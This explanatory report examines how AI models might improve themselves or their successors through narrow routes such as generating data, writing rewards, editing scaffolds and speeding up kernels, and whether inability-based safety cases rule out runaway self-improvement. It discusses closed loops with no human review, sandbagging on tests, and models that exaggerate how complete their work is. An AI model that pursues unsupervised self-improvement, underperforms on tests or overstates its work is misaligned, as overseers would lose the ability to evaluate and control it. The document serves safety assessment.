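# Ways an AI Model Could Improve Itself or Its Successors Without Being Able to Do AI Research

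## What training a model involves and where a model could help itself

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. They first train the model to predict an enormous body of text (pretraining). They then make it useful (post-training), partly by having it imitate good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Finally, they deploy it inside software that lets it read files, run commands and keep notes.

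People used to do all the work of training a model, but models now do some of it, including writing training examples, grading answers, building practice tasks and speeding up the code that trains the next model. These jobs seem different from running a research programme. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the research side of building a model as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Research ability in this sense applies across all of AI development. A narrow route is a way for a model to improve itself or a successor using one specific skill. This report covers six narrow routes: generating training data, writing reward functions, building training environments, distilling into a successor, rewriting a scaffold and speeding up kernels. Most of these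 terms are easiest to explain by following a model through its development.

### Pretraining

In pretraining the model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as making this sum as large as possible, on average over all the texts in the collection:

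log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one half contributes about −0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred about −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it, which is why this stage can be so large. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Most of a model's general capability comes from pretraining, according to *Controllable AI* (2026).

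A model could first help itself through the training data, by writing new text or helping to choose what to include. DeepSeek had a small model grade the quality of documents that mix text and pictures, and it discarded machine-written text that added little to the collection. Many developers now also add a shorter stage, called mid-training, before post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this stage as using 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking and backtracking.

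Every stage of training relies on arithmetic on large tables of numbers. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip. It can spend much of its running time fetching numbers from memory, so combining several kernels into one can save time by avoiding repeated fetches. DeepSeek replaced four kernels with one that halves the memory traffic for one step of the computation. In its model, the most common type of layer, which makes up 30 of the 40 layers, runs as 15 kernels while the model reads a prompt and 11 while it writes the reply. A faster kernel should lower the cost of producing the model's answers without changing them. Because kernels run both during training and afterwards, a model could help itself at either point by making them faster.

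### Imitation

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response. According to *Controllable AI*, this draws out and formats the model's existing capabilities more than it teaches new ones. The open model Olmo 3 illustrates the scale of each stage, since its developers published every stage and dataset with *Olmo 3* (2025). For one 7-billion-parameter version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, about 2.3 million worked examples for imitation and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

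Two other models wrote those 2.3 million examples. This is distillation: training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A cookery student who learns to reproduce a chef's dishes without seeing the recipes is doing something similar. There is also a variant, on-policy distillation, in which the student cooks and the chef comments at each step. The student model writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. DeepSeek used it to merge specialists. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the company first trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained one student to minimise the average of

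log P_student − log P_teacher

over text that the student itself produces. The penalty is heaviest where the student favours text to which the teacher gives a low probability. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the company used more than 40 teachers, and its software allows a teacher to differ from the student in architecture.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, with one point for a pass and none for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber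 and Denain make this point in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, in an account of the trade in training tasks.

The reward function is the rule or program that calculates the number used as the reward. Paying warehouse packers by the parcel is a reward function, and it leads to fast but possibly careless packing. DeepSeek's reward function, for instance, subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the model's reasoning, up to a cap, and the penalty is smaller when the instructions ask for more effort. A model that can write or revise rules like this has a second way to improve itself or its successors.

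The reward function often contains a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an output is right. Verifiers are useful because an answer can be quick to check even if it took a long time to find, as with a finished sudoku. Test suites can check code, and proof checkers can check mathematics. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers trained only on prompts with a clear programmatic check, so they did not need a separate reward model whose noise could obscure the reward signal. Where no such check exists, another model can grade the answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls such a grader a judge and reserves "verifier" for checks with guarantees. The wider sense of "verifier", which includes judges, is convenient as long as one remembers that a judge can be wrong.

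A training environment is a task together with its starting state, tools and grader. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model has to use a copy of the Airbnb website to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates. It clicks and types to navigate the site, and a program checks its final answer. DeepSeek treats each task as a combination of a problem, an environment and a verification system. It has trained its own model to build such combinations, though it calls this ability far from perfect. Developers can also train a model to imitate successful attempts from an environment, in which case building environments is also a way of generating data. The borders between the routes are generally not sharp.

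### Deployment in a scaffold

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but its scaffold can still change. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that turns a model into an agent, something that acts, looks at the result and acts again. The same model can get more done with a better scaffold. Because a scaffold consists of text and code, a model with access to the files can read and edit it like any other program. DeepSeek and others also use scaffolds during training, by running reinforcement learning with the model already inside one.

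### The cycle that the routes share

All six routes can run on the same cycle. The model proposes a change, the change gets a trial run, a check scores the result, and whatever passes goes back into the data, weights or code from which the next round starts. Anthropic describes a small case, a test in which Claude receives code that trains a little model and has to make it faster. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, while the goal and the correctness checks stay fixed. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put the cycle into symbols. Let A_t be the system at round t, meaning its models and its scaffold. P proposes a candidate, F attaches feedback to it, and R decides what to retain:

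A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))

If R rejects the candidate, A_{t+1} is the same as A_t, and the round has used some computing time. The formula depends heavily on F because "better" only means better according to some check. Chen and colleagues trace the typical failures of self-improvement to that dependence.

| Route | What the model proposes | A typical check | Where the kept change goes |
|---|---|---|---|
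| Training data | Problems, worked answers, rewritten documents | An answer key, a filter or a judge | The training set, then the weights |
| Reward functions | A scoring program or a marking scheme | A training run, and a look at the behaviour that results | The training code, then the weights |
| Training environments | A task with its tools and grader | Trial attempts and an inspection for faults | The pool of tasks, then the weights |
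| Distillation | Its own answers, or its probabilities for each token | A filter on the answers, or tests of the student | The student's weights |
| Scaffolds | New prompts, tools, notes or control code | A score on a set of tasks | The files around the model |
| Kernels | A faster version of a numerical program | A comparison with the old output, and a timer | The software that trains and runs models |

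The routes differ in how soon they lead to an improvement. New data, rewards, environments and teacher outputs have no effect until someone trains a model with them. An edited scaffold can take effect the next time the agent starts. A faster kernel frees chip time, but no model becomes more capable until someone uses that time for further training or experiments. Distillation fits the cycle least well, because a teacher can produce a large batch of answers at once, with hardly any check on each.

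### One-off, repeated and recursive gains

Suppose a model rewrites a kernel and makes training 10% cheaper. If it stops there, the gain is one-off. If it goes on to find savings in other kernels, the gain is repeated, but the model is no better at finding savings than before, and the easy ones will presumably run out. The gain becomes recursive if cheaper training leads to a model that finds savings faster or finds bigger ones.

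Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a notation that brings out the difference:

X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; Φ_k)

Here X is what is being improved, Φ is the feedback, and I is what Liu and colleagues call the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A gain is repeated if the same improver acts in every round, and recursive if the improver itself gets better from one round to the next. They stress that a series of increasingly strong agents does not establish a recursive gain, because the agents can keep scoring higher on their tasks while the improver stays the same.

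*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A round shows "positive recursive gain" if the old system helped produce the new one, and the new one can then make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Passing the test doesn't show how large the gain is. If successive improvements of equal worth take 10 days, then 9, then 8.9, each round passes even though the process has barely sped up.

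Usage in the literature is looser than this, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, whether or not the gains grow. Zhou and colleagues require only that a system modify itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for later tasks and later modifications. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between "weak" self-improvement, which optimises within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, and a "strong" kind that improves the ability to improve.

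### Itself or a successor, alone or under direction

The term "self-improvement" also makes it unclear which model benefits. An agent that edits its own scaffold or notes improves the system it is part of. A model that writes training data usually improves a different model, which may be a later version of itself, a smaller relative or an unrelated design, as with DeepSeek's many teachers. Some methods update a model's weights while it is in use, but changing the weights usually requires another training run, which produces a successor.

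In most of the work so far, a developer rather than the model set the goal, supplied the computers and started the cycle. Chen and colleagues sort the cases into three groups by who or what validates the improvement. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal checks the improvements while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey in this group. In the third, called a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. The same narrow skill can be used in all three. For example, a model that writes good reward functions at a developer's request could also write them unasked if it had access to a training run.

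Some arguments for a model's safety rest on the claim that, because it cannot do AI research, it could not set off runaway self-improvement, a process in which each improvement makes the next one faster or larger with little human work in between. The questions are whether a model without research ability could still start such a process, or contribute a large part of one, through the narrow routes, and whether the tests developers now run would detect it.

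## The argument that a model unable to do research cannot run away

The safety argument from a lack of research ability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To set off runaway self-improvement, a model would have to drive sustained AI progress itself, with little human work.
2. Driving sustained AI progress takes research ability.
3. Tests and experience show that this model lacks research ability.
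4. So this model could not set off runaway self-improvement, even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Premise 1 is close to a definition of "runaway". Premise 3 is about one model, so the developer has to check it again for the next one. Premise 2 is the general claim that the gains a model might make without research ability, such as a faster kernel or useful training data, could not add up to progress that continues once people stop doing the research. It doesn't rule out the gains themselves, so one impressive result from a narrow route doesn't refute it.

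The argument is attractive because it lets a developer assume the worst about the model's goals, provided that the model isn't hiding what it can do. A developer who relies instead on the model's good behaviour has to worry that it behaves well only when someone is watching.

### How safety cases argue from inability

Arguments of this kind come from an older engineering practice. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four groups:

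- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but would not.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicts that early safety cases will probably rely on inability and later ones mostly won't, because systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds.

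Inability is a demanding claim because, for Clymer and colleagues, it must hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. For self-improvement, this means the model must be unable to make progress with a training run of its own, even if the developer would never let it start one.

Nobody can safely test directly whether a system could cause a catastrophe, so the developer tests it on proxy tasks. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm. It then designs the tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developer has to show that the system fails even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tasks, because without fine-tuning a model may do badly only because it was poorly prompted or is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The developer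 also has to argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, that the system will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system itself.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one of these, the system helps a technically minded non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. As a proxy for this scenario, they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must use hacking skills to find a string hidden in a target system. The evaluators compare the scores with what people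 at each skill level achieve unaided.

Every such replacement depends on a further claim, for instance that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues call these "side-claims" and list ways they could fail, or "defeaters". Commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly on. Scores on separate tasks could also understate what a system can do by combining skills. In their view, the hardest problem is how a developer can know that it has identified all the relevant risk models.

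A partial answer is to test whether a system can manage the easiest routes to self-improvement, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If it can't, it probably can't manage the harder ones either. But a system that fails at the harder routes may still manage an easier one.

This matters for self-improvement because replacing a team of researchers is probably the hardest way for a model to drive AI progress. A model's failure to do so is reassuring only if there is no easier way. Premise 2 asserts that there is none, which in the template of Goemans and colleagues would be a side-claim that needs its own evidence.

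The requirement that the system stay incapable also matters more than usual for self-improvement, because modifying a model is the risk itself. In a safety case about biological weapons, modification is a complication, since somebody might later train the model on dangerous material. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers address later modification by monitoring capabilities after deployment or by showing a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even much easier versions of the task. They want the margin to be large because better scaffolds can make a model more capable without retraining.

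In a safety case about self-improvement, the danger is the modification itself. Suppose a model can't do research in September but helps produce a successor that can in December. The September test was accurate but didn't establish safety. The developer would have to show both that the model can't do research and that it couldn't bring about a model that can.

### The argument in use

Anthropic relies on part of this argument in its risk assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives two conditions, either of which would meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that the model could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because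 of automation. Anthropic concluded that neither condition held.

Anthropic gave most weight to its own experience in judging whether the model could replace its employees. They had used the model extensively before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, "especially relatively senior ones". They found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored key instructions and kept repeating actions that weren't working. Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's older automated research tasks, so the company no longer ran those tasks.

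OpenAI ties its own self-improvement thresholds to similar roles: "High" refers to a research engineer assistant, and "Critical" to a superhuman research agent.

Outside testers have found fairly consistent strengths and weaknesses. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models' abilities, tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's previous evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but the tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

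METR reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, in findings that Anthropic reproduces in the card. The model did particularly well on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It did worse than experts on a task that required open-ended research and a written report, and on a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR still expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably and to automate limited parts of their work. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks with checkable results, but again thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, with some uncertainty.

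These results support premise 3 if "research ability" means the ability to do the whole job. They are much less reassuring about parts of the job, because models are strongest where feedback is clear and plentiful, as it is for some of the narrow routes, such as speeding up kernels.

Anthropic's finding is also narrower than the conclusion that a misaligned model could not set off runaway self-improvement. The company assesses automated research mainly as a source of fast progress that could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. It assesses misaligned models separately, including whether they could act covertly. The finding that a model can't replace Anthropic's researchers could supply premise 3, but concluding that the model can't start a runaway process also requires premise 2.

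METR (2026) also questioned Anthropic's assessments, judging that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. More importantly for premise 2, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

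The disagreement continued when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 also did not cross the threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This dispute is about the pace of research, which can rise even while no model can replace a researcher.

### Why research judgement might be the bottleneck

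In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert gives a reason to think that progress depends on research ability, even though models are so good at many of the component tasks. He agrees that models are already improving themselves, and he expects them to take over much of the engineering and then the basic research, including choices about a model's settings and architecture. But he doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff. He says runaway growth requires a closed loop, improvements that get bigger from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He thinks friction will undermine all three, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

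One source of friction is that the research models can automate is too narrow. An agent can work on a single number, such as a model's average error in predicting unfamiliar text, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful to people. Lambert argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once. Based on his experience as a practitioner rather than on measurement, he estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the developer wants to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

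He also cites AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for model architectures and settings, as a precedent. It generated great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. He expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon, because "intuition and managing complexity" remain the core of what those researchers contribute.

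A related difficulty is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four agents working in parallel, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

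1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 80% of the work of AI research ten times faster, and the other 20% is judgement that takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents' share took no time, research would be at most five times faster.

This is a good reason to take premise 2 seriously, but a fivefold speed-up would still be very large, and the formula treats the 80% as fixed. If the faster work produced a model that could do half of the remaining judgement work, the share would rise to 90% and the ceiling would double to tenfold. So Amdahl's law supports premise 2 only if improvements made through narrow skills do little to automate the judgement part of the job.

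Lambert's last source of friction is control over resources. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on computing for research, and he thinks they are unlikely to let models use all of it to run experiments from start to finish. This seems right, but in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues it belongs under control rather than inability, because it would limit a model with excellent research ability as much as one with none. It also gives little reassurance about narrow routes that need little computing or that a company runs deliberately.

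METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 give a more specific reason to think that judgement matters. METR suspects that much AI research involves sparser and more expensive feedback than the usual tests do. A programmer who changes a kernel can time it again within minutes. Someone who changes the mixture of pretraining data may need an expensive training run to learn whether the change helped, and even then the result may be ambiguous. A researcher who gets few attempts has to predict what will work and devise cheaper experiments that give an early indication. METR calls these skills judgement or "taste", and found Mythos 5.1 below expert level in them.

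Anthropic reports similar weaknesses in biology, where experts and non-experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on open-ended design problems. The model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, but it rarely proposed an approach that reviewers considered new. It tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it, and it built on weak questions instead of challenging them. Its plans were too optimistic and did not account for how errors compound over many steps, which would be a serious handicap in a closed loop, where no person would catch the mistakes. This is only indirect evidence about AI research. The testers also generally used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that version.

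These observations are reasonable evidence that current models have worse research judgement than experts, and that people rely heavily on judgement when they develop AI. They don't show that progress can't continue without good judgement. Researchers need it partly because they can try only a few of their ideas. A model that can try thousands of small changes, each with a quick and reliable check, may need less of it.

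### The premise that the narrow routes put in doubt

The narrow routes mainly cast doubt on premise 2, and could do so even if every test of research ability were accurate. A model might use search in place of judgement for long enough to matter, by repeatedly proposing changes, testing them and keeping the better ones without much idea of why they work. The process could also produce research ability without requiring it at the start, since a model with poor judgement might write training data or build environments from which its successor learns better judgement.

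Someone who accepts premise 2 can reply to both that quick checks exist for only some kinds of progress, and that the easy gains within those may soon run out. Data and environments that teach judgement may also be hard to make without already having judgement. And when a model succeeds at a narrow task, the research ability may have come from people who chose a worthwhile goal, built a sound check and noticed when the results stopped meaning anything.

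## Two replies: narrow routes may be enough, and pace is what counts

People who doubt that a lack of research ability makes a model safe give two replies. Some say that most AI progress consists of routine work that models already do well, so a model may not need research ability to drive it. Others would define the danger threshold without mentioning research ability. They argue that if the worry is AI progress becoming too fast, developers should monitor its speed, whichever skills produce it.

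### The argument from incremental work

In its June essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic considers the objection that choosing which problems to work on matters most, so a model without this judgement is only a capable assistant. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Anthropic thinks Claude now excels at this kind of work. It also thinks large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how soon they get results.

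One of Anthropic's examples shows what "see what breaks, fix it" can involve. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Finding the flag took patience more than research taste, but the jobs would have kept crashing until somebody found it.

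Anthropic's cautious conclusion is that AI progress will undergo "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest, so each researcher would steer far more work than before. Anthropic's bolder conclusion is that research taste may be just another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

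The word "compounding" seems too strong for the cautious version. By Amdahl's law, if setting direction is 5% of the work and never gets any faster, research as a whole can become at most 20 times faster. Each new model could bring research closer to that limit but not past it. Anthropic has already met a smaller limit of this kind: as Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Still, running research even five or ten times faster would make a company very different, even if its models still failed every test of research taste.

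The argument is also about something broader than a narrow route. Claude writes code, looks for faults and runs experiments across most of Anthropic's work, whereas a model that could only write kernels would cover a small part of it. Only the idea that a long series of small, checked improvements can achieve much of what people usually credit to insight carries over to the narrow routes.

### A weak claim and a strong one

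It is easy to slide from "models can speed up AI progress without research ability" to "models can run away without research ability". The two claims need very different evidence, so it helps to keep them apart:

- The weak claim is that narrow skills could make AI progress dangerously fast sooner than tests of research ability suggest, while people still choose the direction.
- The strong claim is that the narrow routes could produce runaway self-improvement by themselves, with people contributing hardly anything.

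METR holds a version of the weak claim. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk because it could not fully automate research. The review describes a hypothetical case in which AI systems do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people remain in charge of the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become massively faster. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to show this.

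Anthropic's cautious conclusion is also a version of the weak claim. The company describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. It thinks we are probably heading into the second.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November, provides the best evidence for the weak claim. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. In September, working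 from less internal information, METR had thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. If both judgements are right, AI helped roughly double the pace of progress at a leading company before it could replace the company's researchers.

The figure warrants caution because the team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure supports the idea that AI can greatly speed up progress before it can do the whole job, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the narrow routes and how much from the general help that a coding assistant gives a researcher.

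The strong claim has more tentative support. The clearest statement of it comes from Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a paper that grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They define a threshold that AI agents would cross if they could improve to catastrophic capabilities under four conditions:

- The improvement happens quickly, for instance within a year.
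- The resulting capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The agents use less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training.
- They have no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

None of these conditions mentions research ability, and Clymer and colleagues write that reaching the threshold "may but need not coincide with research automation". They describe two ways agents could reach it. In "recursive software R&D", agents improve their own algorithms, which makes them better at improving algorithms. That sounds like research. In "recursive learning", the training method stays fixed, so nobody has to think of a better algorithm. A model generates training data, trains on it, becomes better at generating data and repeats the cycle until the feedback becomes strong. This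 is a version of the strong claim that relies on a single narrow route, but Clymer and colleagues call both paths speculative hypotheses and allow that AI agents may never cross the threshold.

METR's finding supports the strong claim much less than the weak one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the finding strongly shifted his expectations about how soon AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately raised his expectation that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. He still regards that acceleration as "far from inevitable", partly because researchers, human or AI, need computing power to test their ideas and may run short of it. If such acceleration is uncertain even with AI systems that can do all of AI research, a doubled pace is weak evidence that models with only narrow skills could achieve it.

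### Who chooses the direction

An obvious objection to the argument from incremental work is that somebody has to decide what to scale up and what counts as broken. One of Anthropic's own projects, published in April 2026, illustrates this. Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric, and working on a problem with such a clear scale is much easier than deciding what to study. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

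Anthropic also tried to measure judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%.

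This is a low bar, since Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months matters more than either figure, and it gives some support to the idea that research taste is an ability like any other. But a model that can choose the next step in an investigation may still be unable to choose what to investigate. Anthropic grants that more data and computing may be unable to produce a great researcher's judgement.

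The objection is a serious problem for the strong claim. If people contribute almost nothing, either the model has to supply the direction or a fixed process has to keep working without new direction. The objection has much less force against the weak claim, because an AI company employs many people to supply direction. A misaligned model working there would not need to pick good research problems, because its developers would pick them and also give it the computers.

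### Defining the threshold by the result

A developer could avoid much of this dispute by defining its threshold by what happens to AI progress. Anthropic moved partly in this direction in March 2025, when it split its threshold for AI research in two. One part concerned a skill, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the other a result, a dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling".

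Anthropic had trouble applying thresholds based on skills. In February 2026, it wrote on the page where it records changes to its safety policy that it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). When it announced a rewrite of the policy later that month, it said that capability levels fixed in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and that models would clearly approach a threshold without anyone being sure they had passed it (Anthropic, 2026).

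The current policy still has one condition about skill and one about the result, and meeting either is enough. The result is a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic described in February as compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. On April 2 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace at which capabilities improve.

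The difference is larger than it may seem, as an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year the computing used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the effective increase has to be 9 × 9 = 81. If computing still only triples, algorithms have to supply the rest:

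3 × 27 = 81

Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers also need computing for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes roughly four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. In the same model, doubling productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times (√2) as fast. In Anthropic's example, where algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress would be only about 20% faster.

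### Why the result should cover every route

Such a threshold is attractive because nobody has to list the ways a model might contribute. A faster kernel lets a company do more training with the same chips, and better data and environments make the next model more capable. These gains should eventually show up in aggregate capabilities. Ten changes that each made progress 7% faster would together roughly double its pace, although none would look alarming alone. Goemans and colleagues worried about how a developer can know that it has thought of every risk model. A threshold based on the result largely avoids that problem, because even a route that nobody had thought of should affect the result.

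It should also capture the effects of unreleased models. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. If such a model helps build its successors, it affects the pace of progress even if it is never released.

In practice the coverage is less complete, because Anthropic also requires that automation of research or engineering plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing. A kernel written by a model presumably counts as automated engineering, even though its effect resembles that of buying more chips. Recursive learning is harder to classify, because when a model improves by generating data for a training process that people designed long ago, it is not obvious that anyone has automated research or engineering.

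Anthropic narrowed the threshold further in July. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company saw before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. If people's ideas were running out and AI made up the difference, so that overall progress stayed steady, AI might be responsible for most of the progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is supposed to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

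### The problem of finding out late

Even a perfect measure of pace would mostly reflect progress that has already happened. On November 5, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed the early warning threshold. At double the ordinary pace, more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress happens during a delay of nearly four months.

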